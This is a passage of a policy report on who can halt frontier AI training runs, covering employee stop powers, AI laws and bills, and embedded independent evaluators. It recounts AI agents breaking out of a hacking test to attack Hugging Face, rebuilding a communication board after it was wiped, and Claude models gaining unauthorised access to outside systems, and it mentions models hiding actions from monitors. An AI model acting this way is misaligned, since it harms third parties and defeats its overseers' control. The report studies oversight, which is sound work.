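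The power to stop would probably have made no difference in May, because nobody who saw the traffic thought it warranted a stop. On 27 June, the on-call staff had an alert, a correct account of what the agents were doing and, it seems, the authority to stop them, but they judged the activity tolerable. They did not have to persuade a reluctant executive, and no rule prevented them from acting. Someone outside the research effort might have judged the same alert differently, but might also have taken longer to understand it.

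Hugging Face then did what OpenAI had not, but it could only protect its own systems and could not stop the agents at their source. Wiping the message board had not worked either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new board within days after OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and restarted the tests.

Better monitoring might have helped the on-call staff. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Insiders at a large developer also don't necessarily know what every model there is doing. CyberScoop reports that an experimental model drove most of the attack and that only a small number of OpenAI staff used it.

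Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the on-call decision was not the only misjudgement, and some of the people best placed to order a halt had already heard reasons for caution.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking OpenAI's judgement. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the week from 7 to 13 July. That period, which OpenAI chose, did not include its decision of 27 June.

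### A short halt that any employee can order

One proposal is to let any employee halt a run briefly, but require approval from someone more senior for a longer halt. It is modeled on the "andon cord" in Toyota's factories. Any worker can pull the cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI developer might, for example, let any employee stop a run for two hours, the head of safety for two days, and a board committee for longer.

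The short limit on each halt keeps the loss of training time small. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Suppose that each of 200 people could stop a run, and that each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so wrongly in any month. At least one wrongful halt would then occur in about 18% of months. If every halt lasted two hours, the run would lose an average of 24 minutes of training a month, plus the time needed to restart. If every halt lasted a week, it would lose about 34 hours. With the two-hour limit, wrongful halts would seem to be a minor interruption compared with the hardware faults that already affect large runs.

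Weak evidence could also justify a halt that causes little disruption. The engineers who saw odd traffic in May did not have enough evidence to shut down a major project. They might have had enough to pause it for two hours and investigate, although they might not have found the cause in that time.

However, people with the power to stop a run may not use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him and nobody pressed the marked stop button, and he later died. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, and the danger was obvious. An employee looking at ambiguous logs, with colleagues' work and perhaps a bonus at stake, has many more reasons to hesitate. Perez also notes the opposite failure, in which someone presses the button without cause and the sudden stop injures people.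 The risk from an unnecessary stop is smaller for a training run with a recent checkpoint.

Protection from retaliation would help, and some exists. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and the company promises to protect them. But the run continues while a report is investigated, and the report must concern a breach, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is bad has nothing to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision, so that a junior employee could object without facing retaliation.

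Clear limits would give employees a rule to cite when stopping an AI system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single large AI project, recommends board-approved red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in research. An engineer who sees a system cross such a line could stop it without first having to persuade others of how dangerous it is.

It is harder to decide what should happen when the two hours run out. If the run resumes unless a senior manager extends the halt, that manager can let the warning lapse by doing nothing. Keeping the run halted until a named manager signs a restart would make someone take responsibility for going on. False alarms would cost more under this rule, but a named manager would have had to give a written reason for a decision like the one of 27 June. Staff would still need a way to take the warning past that manager,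 or the cord would only delay a decision the company had already made.

### Fast and well informed, but not independent

Employees can see the logs, the test results and the model itself, and they can act within minutes. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Few outsiders could have found these cases. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then temporarily halted reinforcement learning. It didn't need a regulator's order to do so. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes, however, that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were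 followed.

Both companies could therefore stop quickly once they recognised a problem. Staying stopped is harder because the costs grow every week. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. By late September, according to Basu, it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make those decisions harder. Even so, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

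Executives do sometimes accept such costs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced another slowdown. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay to training. The delay to training is the stronger evidence that a developer can voluntarily restrain itself. The announcement came nine months after the company gave up its written promise to pause, so the promise may matter less than who is in charge.

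Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Relying on insiders in this way has a weakness, because the company would be judging its own work and a new chief executive could judge it differently. Anthropic's board, Trust and staff also could not stop a run at OpenAI or Google. If they expect a rival to carry on, they have a reason to keep going even when they think everyone should stop, and changing a company's internal rules does not remove that reason.

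## What can regulators stop now, and what would proposed laws add?

A law can bind every developer in a country, so a company that halted a run under it would not have to worry about domestic rivals continuing theirs. Hardly any AI law now in force provides for halting training. Regulators in Europe and Asia can suspend a service or take a product off the market, but American frontier AI laws don't give officials even those powers. Several proposals would go further, but most of them deal with finished models, and few of those that would cover training specify who could allow a halted run to resume.

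### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI governance instruments to find which require anyone to stop an AI system. He chose national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws such as vehicle codes, which cover older activities that now use AI, and laws that only prohibit a certain output, such as intimate deepfakes.

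Perez looked for binding rules that give a public authority the power to order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require a built-in means of stopping. He also noted whether each halt would apply to a running system, a service, a product's presence on the market, or the decision to develop or deploy a model.

Seven of the forty contain a binding rule of at least one kind. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other 33 either don't deal with stopping or have no legal force on the point. The proportion depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty are American statutes on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28.

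The only commitments to delay or withhold development are voluntary. They appear in developers' own safety frameworks and in the pledges that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The binding rules apply instead to systems in use, to services and to products on the market.

One of the Korean acts comes closest to an exception. It lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The provision covers operating the technology as well as supplying it to outsiders, so an agency might argue that it applies to a reinforcement-learning run in which a model is taking actions. The agency would still have to show imminent physical harm, which would be hard for most of the dangers people worry about in training. Perez also doubts that a power spread across a whole government, with no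 dedicated institution, could work in an emergency.

Governments can sometimes use powers created for another field, which Perez leaves out of his count. In June 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models. But export controls govern who may have access to a technology, so they are poorly suited to halting a training run inside a developer's own data centre.

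### Article 93 and a model still in training

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning applications, and for the general-purpose models they are built on. Perez finds only one binding stop provision that applies to the models, Article 93(1)(c). It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

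This provision does not cover a model still in its first training run, because all three measures concern supply to the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Even if a model alarmed its testers, the Commission could not use Article 93(1)(c) until the developer tried to sell it.

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to meet its other duties under the Act, or to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has revealed. The Commission might use these powers to press a company to pause further training of a model already on sale. But the article does not mention pausing, and the company would have good grounds to object.

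A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore have early warning of many large runs, but the EU has not given it the power to stop them.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to proceed with development only if they find a model's risks acceptable, and otherwise to keep the model off the market or withdraw it as necessary. As Perez points out, the signatory makes that judgement itself. The commitment is therefore roughly what a developer's own safety framework already provides.

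The Act's best-known stop rule has even less to do with training. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have a "stop" button or something similar. The person overseeing the system at the organisation that uses it can press the button, but no public authority can.

### What American officials can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 in June 2026. Under it, the National Security Agency works with other agencies on classified tests of models' hacking abilities and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. The order also does not name anyone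 who may order a halt.

The White House had considered a stronger measure. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government license AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted.

The president could not have introduced compulsory permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the courts would otherwise have blocked the scheme at once, according to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal. The weakness of the voluntary version, according to another Just Security article, is that it cannot bind a developer that does not want to take part.

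*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It treats the government's benchmark as groundwork for a compulsory regime, because any such regime would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous. That is a fair point about both releases and halts, since officials could run the same tests on a checkpoint. The benchmark would help much less with approving a new run, because there would be no model to test yet. The tests also concern hacking, so they would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

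The arrangement has been less voluntary than the order suggests. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result of the June export controls "de facto licensing". The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Officials have therefore gained something like approval power over releases, on terms the public can't read, but no comparable power over training.

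State laws mainly give officials information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials can seek civil penalties if a developer fails to report, but Perez finds that neither law lets them interrupt the model, even while the incident continues.

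One provision of California's law may affect training indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A developer that promised in its framework to halt training at a certain level of capability and then kept going could face such a claim. The sum is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier run, and the threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less.

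Illinois's SB 315, which Perez's survey does not cover, was signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit might reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, but probably only after the training run was over.

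Perez counts only one American rule as a binding stop requirement, and it concerns labelling. California's AI Transparency Act requires a company that licenses out its AI system to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. Other licensees can keep using the system.

### China's powers over services

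Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct illegal content or if the circumstances are serious. Under measures in effect since July 2026, a provider of AI services that imitate human interaction must limit or stop the service if it discovers a major security threat, and must keep the records. Regulators can order the service stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections. Services offered to the public may also have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which gives officials a say before a service opens.

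None of these powers extends to a training run. The 2023 measures treat training as a remedy, requiring providers that find illegal content to correct the fault by means such as further training. Perez attributes this to the rules' purpose, which is to control information. Regulators with that aim have little reason to care about a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### Licences before training

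Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed requiring licences or other approval for training itself. A developer would need the regulator's approval before starting a run above a compute threshold. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay dangerous runs instead of letting them proceed, but it would also delay safe ones.

If the regulator that grants a licence could also suspend it during a training run, its staff might be slow to reverse their own decision.

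Congress is considering a weaker form of advance review. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require any developer whose systems exceed a compute threshold to take part. The tests would take place before a model reached the market, but the developer might already have been using it internally for months.

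### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The bill had not become law when he wrote in October.

The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a developer to take such steps after a "covered incident". The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent.

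Covered incidents include a loss of control, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary must determine that one of these has already happened, so a test result would not be enough, however strongly it suggested that an incident was coming.

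Halting training is not among the steps that developers must be able to take. The Secretary's orders "may include" those steps, which leaves some room for others. An order to stop inference would in effect halt reinforcement learning but not pre-training. A developer's lawyer would also argue that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to include it, as California's legislators did two years earlier in S.B. 1047. That bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" that expressly included the training run. It would have placed a similar duty on operators of computing clusters, who could have stopped a run independently of the developer. But it would not have given any official the power to order a halt.

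Another difficulty is that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills when they broke out. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, and the department could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. They would need to settle whether the exclusion applies to such a case before the bill could deal with the most serious AI incident of the summer.

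The order would also have come late, because OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents' part in the breach, and a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The bill lets the department investigate and subpoena documents, but officials would first need a reason to investigate.

The bill covers a developer if it supplies an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. These limits exempt small firms, but they also exempt a rich laboratory that trains a very capable model and sells nothing, although the department could revise the definitions each year.

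The penalties are large enough to matter to most companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. The maximum European fine would reach that amount for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The bill is much less complete on what happens after the order. The developer must preserve the model's weights and confirm that it has complied, and the department must verify this. But the bill sets no deadline for ending the halt and doesn't describe what evidence would justify a restart. A developer can challenge the order by asking the Secretary to reconsider or by going to court, but neither route is designed for a company that accepts the order, fixes the fault and wants permission to resume.

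### Amodei's waiting period and power to block

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally. The law would therefore apply much earlier than a test before release.

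The strongest proposed power would let government agencies block training or deployment. They could use it if a model reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Developers usually discover a model's capabilities by testing checkpoints, so this power would make most sense if agencies could stop a run partway through. But it might only let them refuse the next run, and a bill would have to specify which.

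Amodei's separate proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model before using it to improve later ones. The wait would not directly delay training, and researchers could keep working with older models or without any. If a company finished a stronger model every 120 days, it could use its newest model for research half the time under a 60-day wait and a quarter of the time under a 90-day wait.

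The rule is aimed at something already happening. Constantin notes that Anthropic had said weeks before the essay appeared that AI was dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind had, just the day before, credited self-improvement for gains in its Gemini model. A fixed wait also has the advantage that work stops by default, as it does under a licence, without an official having to find anything wrong, and everyone knows when it can start again. Enforcement is harder because somebody would have to check which model thousands of employees and automated agents were using for research. This is presumably one reason for placing evaluators inside companies.

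Anthropic has adopted a trial version that lasts 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the training delay announced the same day would last at least six weeks, mainly to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Slashdot reports that, according to the essay's footnotes, smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time. A law that blocked only large runs would also allow such research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a broader temporary pause that would forbid improving frontier models by any means.

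### Which proposals separate the two powers?

The table covers proposals that would affect training or let an official order an emergency stop. "Not settled" means the proposal leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Who approves a run | Who can order a stop | Who allows a restart | Split or joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence (Belfield; ControlAI) | Regulator | Same regulator, if it can suspend the licence | Same regulator | Joined |
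| S.B. 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developer | Developer, on conditions stated in advance | Not settled | Joined, within the company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not settled | Split |
| Temporary pause (Lifland and colleagues) | Nobody, during the pause | US government | US government, once better rules exist | Joined |
| Amodei's five principles | Government agencies, if they can refuse a start | Government agencies, if the power covers runs under way | Not settled, though better safety would presumably be the condition | Joined, unless a law names different agencies |

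None of these proposals gives one public authority the power to approve and another the power to stop. Only the AI Kill Switch Act clearly separates the two powers, because under it no public body would approve anything. The proposals seem to have been written to address whether government should have any power over frontier AI, and how to divide that power has received less attention.

The separation in the bill might not last, either. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the executive order, CISA already helps the National Security Agency develop the tests used to decide which models the government should see before release. If Congress made that voluntary review a compulsory approval and also passed the bill, CISA might have to stop a model it had helped to clear. Giving the emergency power to a different agency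 would avoid this, though that agency would need CISA's test results.

Perez warns that stopping an AI agent may require action by the company that runs the model, the company that runs the agent's software and the owner of the computers. If one agency supervises developers and another supervises computing providers, the two have to act together. This is a reason to put a single body in charge of carrying out a halt, though it need not be the body that approved the run.

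State laws could increase the number of bodies with the power to stop a training run. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If five states each gave an official the power to halt runs alone, a developer operating in all five would face the same risk as in the earlier example of five independent holders, where at least one wrongly stops a safe run 23% of the time. A federal law could let states demand stronger safeguards but give only one body the power to order emergency halts.

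### Do officials know enough to use these powers?

An official who halts a run has to understand a half-finished model at least well enough to tell when its developer is wrong. Perez quotes the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on agency officials who "lack expertise in the systems that they employ". Calo and Citron were writing about software that agencies had chosen to use, and a frontier model in training would be considerably harder to understand. The executive order also spreads AI security tasks among five senior officials without putting any of them in charge, which makes it difficult to build a capable team in one place.

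The government already has some access and expertise. Its AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models since August 2024, and had extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. The National Security Agency has people who understand hacking as well as anyone in the industry. Amodei's proposal would also allow outside organisations to do the testing, so an agency could buy some of the expertise it lacked.

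How much expertise a regulator needs depends on what would trigger a halt. An official can establish that AI agents have broken into another company's computers, or that a developer has skipped a required test, without understanding a model's inner workings. Judging whether a rise in capability has outpaced safety is far harder, and Amodei's blocking power would depend on that judgement. A first law could reasonably start with the simpler triggers, although it would miss dangers that appear without a breach or a broken rule.

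One argument for joining the powers is that a licensing body would have more experience. It would see every large run and learn from each application, while the Department of Homeland Security might go for years without a covered incident and then have to decide within hours. Regular exercises would narrow this gap in experience, but the bill does not provide for them.

### Would such rules mainly protect the largest firms?

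In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it and damage start-ups. The accusation is familiar, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* being "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The economic argument behind it is that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for lawyers, auditors and safety reports, while a new competitor may not be able to. If a licence takes months to obtain, the companies that already have strong models keep their lead.

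In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection from the opposite political direction. Karpf wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei design that regulation when Anthropic was by then winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. In Karpf's view, even a sincere executive should not decide how fast the industry may go.

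High thresholds answer part of Sacks's complaint. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a company with less than $500 million in revenue from the systems concerned, and the state laws put their heaviest duties on large developers. A start-up could therefore grow for years before the rules affected it. But they would still apply once it began to threaten the leaders, when a slow licensing process would most help an established rival.

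The charge that regulation protects the leading companies is weaker against a stop power than against a licence. A licence burdens every applicant, including those whose runs are safe. A power triggered by incidents places little burden on a company until something goes wrong, and it would most likely be used on the companies that have very capable models and could lose control of them, which in the summer of 2026 were OpenAI and Anthropic. A general pause is harder to defend against this charge because it would freeze the current ranking and let the leaders keep selling their existing models.

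Karpf's objection is about who writes the rules, and it applies to the present arrangement at least as much as to a new law. Under the voluntary framework, officials and a few large developers deal with each other on unpublished terms, so a smaller competitor cannot tell whether it is getting the same treatment. Companies would certainly lobby over the thresholds in a statute, but Congress would have to pass it in public, their rivals could read it, and a court could enforce it against the companies that had asked for it.

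## What would independent inspectors need in order to stop a run?

Frontier developers have begun to admit outside inspectors without waiting for Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise gave the evaluators power over the work they would watch, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His essay cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator that can give the bank orders.

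### What the evaluators can see

Until recently, outside testers often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator on site can examine checkpoints and monitoring systems while the run can still be stopped.

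*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts at this kind of inspection. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. That person found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

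Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. The six people from METR have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

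OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints from that run and set its own priorities within agreed limits, which is probably the closest any outsider has come to inspecting a frontier run from within. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

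NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A whole training run could also fit inside Apollo's four-month pilot, and a report published at the end would then come too late to affect it.

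### Who pays them and what they may publish

Nobody has settled how to fund embedded evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Anthropic's own criteria also rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess. But a firm can meet all these conditions and still have a stake in the outcome. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a long halt to the development of new models could hurt the rest of its business.

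The rules on publication are more generous than the rules on money. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports, but it can redact the evidence behind them. It did so with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and did. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because a safety review should not help others build AI faster, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

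Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts a different kind of evidence, which is what Apollo learns from talking to employees. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may also request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer told an evaluator about strange network traffic like the traffic OpenAI's staff saw in May, the evaluator might be able to tell the public only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

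Publication is nearly the only means these evaluators have to pressure a company, so each restriction on it weakens them considerably. An inspector with the power to stop a run would depend less on publication, because a stop order can rest on evidence that only a reviewing body sees.

No independent inspector seems to have the power to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues found none who did in October. The fullest design for embedded assessments, by Charnock and colleagues, does not propose such a power either. It considers four ways to handle a serious finding: no formal procedure, a report to a senior employee, a report to the board or a similar body, and a report to a government. They recommend starting with the employee and the board, and going to a government if those fail. In each case, someone other than the inspectors decides whether to stop the run. Apollo Research's *Principles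 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

### A supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor. They take up Amodei's comparison with banking and argue that Anthropic's plan lacks the features that make bank supervision work: independent pay, a known sequence of escalating steps, and the power to act at the end of that sequence.

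The supervisor's team would work inside the developer with an employee's access, but its pay would come from a fund that all participating developers contribute to and an independent body administers. The body's draft terms cap each contributor's share of the body's own funding at 20%. If the same cap applied to the supervisors' pay, the fund would need at least five contributors. If it had exactly five and one left, the other four would all exceed the cap. Investors could fill the gap, because the draft also allows a levy on large asset owners.

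A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not propose specific limits. If each step took a week, the process would take 21 days, more than a third of a 60-day run. The short emergency stop they propose would let the supervisor halt the work while the dispute continued.

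At the end of the path is a short, published list of actions that the supervisor may stop:

- beginning any training run that would use more than a published amount of computation;
- releasing any model whose capabilities exceed a published limit;
- letting AI agents act on their own outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment.

Under this list, the supervisor could prevent a large run from starting, but the list doesn't mention runs already under way. If a checkpoint gave cause for alarm in the third week of pre-training, none of the three items would clearly apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues surely want more than this, since the first thing they ask of any developer is who can stop the training of a frontier system. A contract could fix this by adding a fourth item, such as continuing a run past a checkpoint that the supervisor has rejected.

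With that addition, one supervisor could block both the start and the continuation of a run. Supervisors might then again be reluctant to reverse their own decisions, but probably less than if they had granted a licence, because they would not have signed an approval.

The person holding the stop power would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow their standard of independence from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could kill astronauts. They also describe how a company could adopt the scheme in name only. The exceptions to the supervisor's access might grow until they covered everything important, or the triggers might be so narrow that nothing ever met them. The developer might also keep the right to end the contract, which would let it dismiss the whole team at once.

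The independent body is the weakest part of the proposal. It would hear the final escalation, define what counts as a completed safety review, and have sole power to extend an emergency stop. Yet the draft terms describe a panel of five to seven people who judge whether companies have given proper answers about who holds control. The panel would not evaluate models or certify safety, and it would update its findings every six months. Such a panel could not sensibly decide at short notice whether a partly trained model was dangerous. The scheme needs either a second, technical body or a much larger version of this one.

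Rosenbacke and colleagues apply their test for company policies to the supervisor as well, so a stop power counts only if somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. A rehearsal need not disrupt the run much. An observer could pick a day without warning, have the supervisor order a halt just after the run saved a checkpoint, and record what happened and who tried to override the order. A high number of real stops would prove little, because either a vigilant supervisor or a careless developer could produce it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

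For now, they ask developers only to publish who holds each power and who can override it. The supervisor would later gain the power to stop a run by contract, and a law would eventually make that power permanent. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the record-keeping they recommend.

### Time to build and time to check

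Inspectors with every legal power can still fall behind if developers build models faster than inspectors can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to publish two numbers for every new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. The review should establish what the model can now do, where people can no longer trust it, and what remains unexplained.

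Suppose a developer trains one model after another, each in 60 days, and reviewing each finished model takes 90 days. By day 360, the developer would have finished six models, and a single review team would have reviewed three. The report on the sixth model would appear 240 days after the model was ready. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but every report would still arrive 30 days after the next model was finished.

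Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about what they call review debt, where a developer trains a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, or that control is lost on the day checking becomes slower. They propose a rule, published in advance, setting out what must be complete before the next big step. It might require certain tests, an investigation of any serious incident, and either an answer to each open question or a signed decision to accept the uncertainty.

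The delay depends heavily on which step the rule holds back. In the example, if no new run could start until the last review was over, each generation would take 150 days instead of 60. If pre-training took 40 of those 60 days, and the developer could pre-train the next model during the review but not begin reinforcement learning, each generation would take 110 days. This version also puts the hold at the point where the model starts to act, although it would miss any danger that arose in pre-training.

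Both numbers are easy to manipulate. A developer can start the building clock late, and a review can finish on time because the reviewers did not understand the material. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep both clocks, record each stage of training separately and retain the raw logs. Until a supervisor exists, developers would have to keep the clocks themselves and disclose this. The rule makes a halt more predictable, but someone still has to judge whether a review is good enough.

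### Four other kinds of inspector

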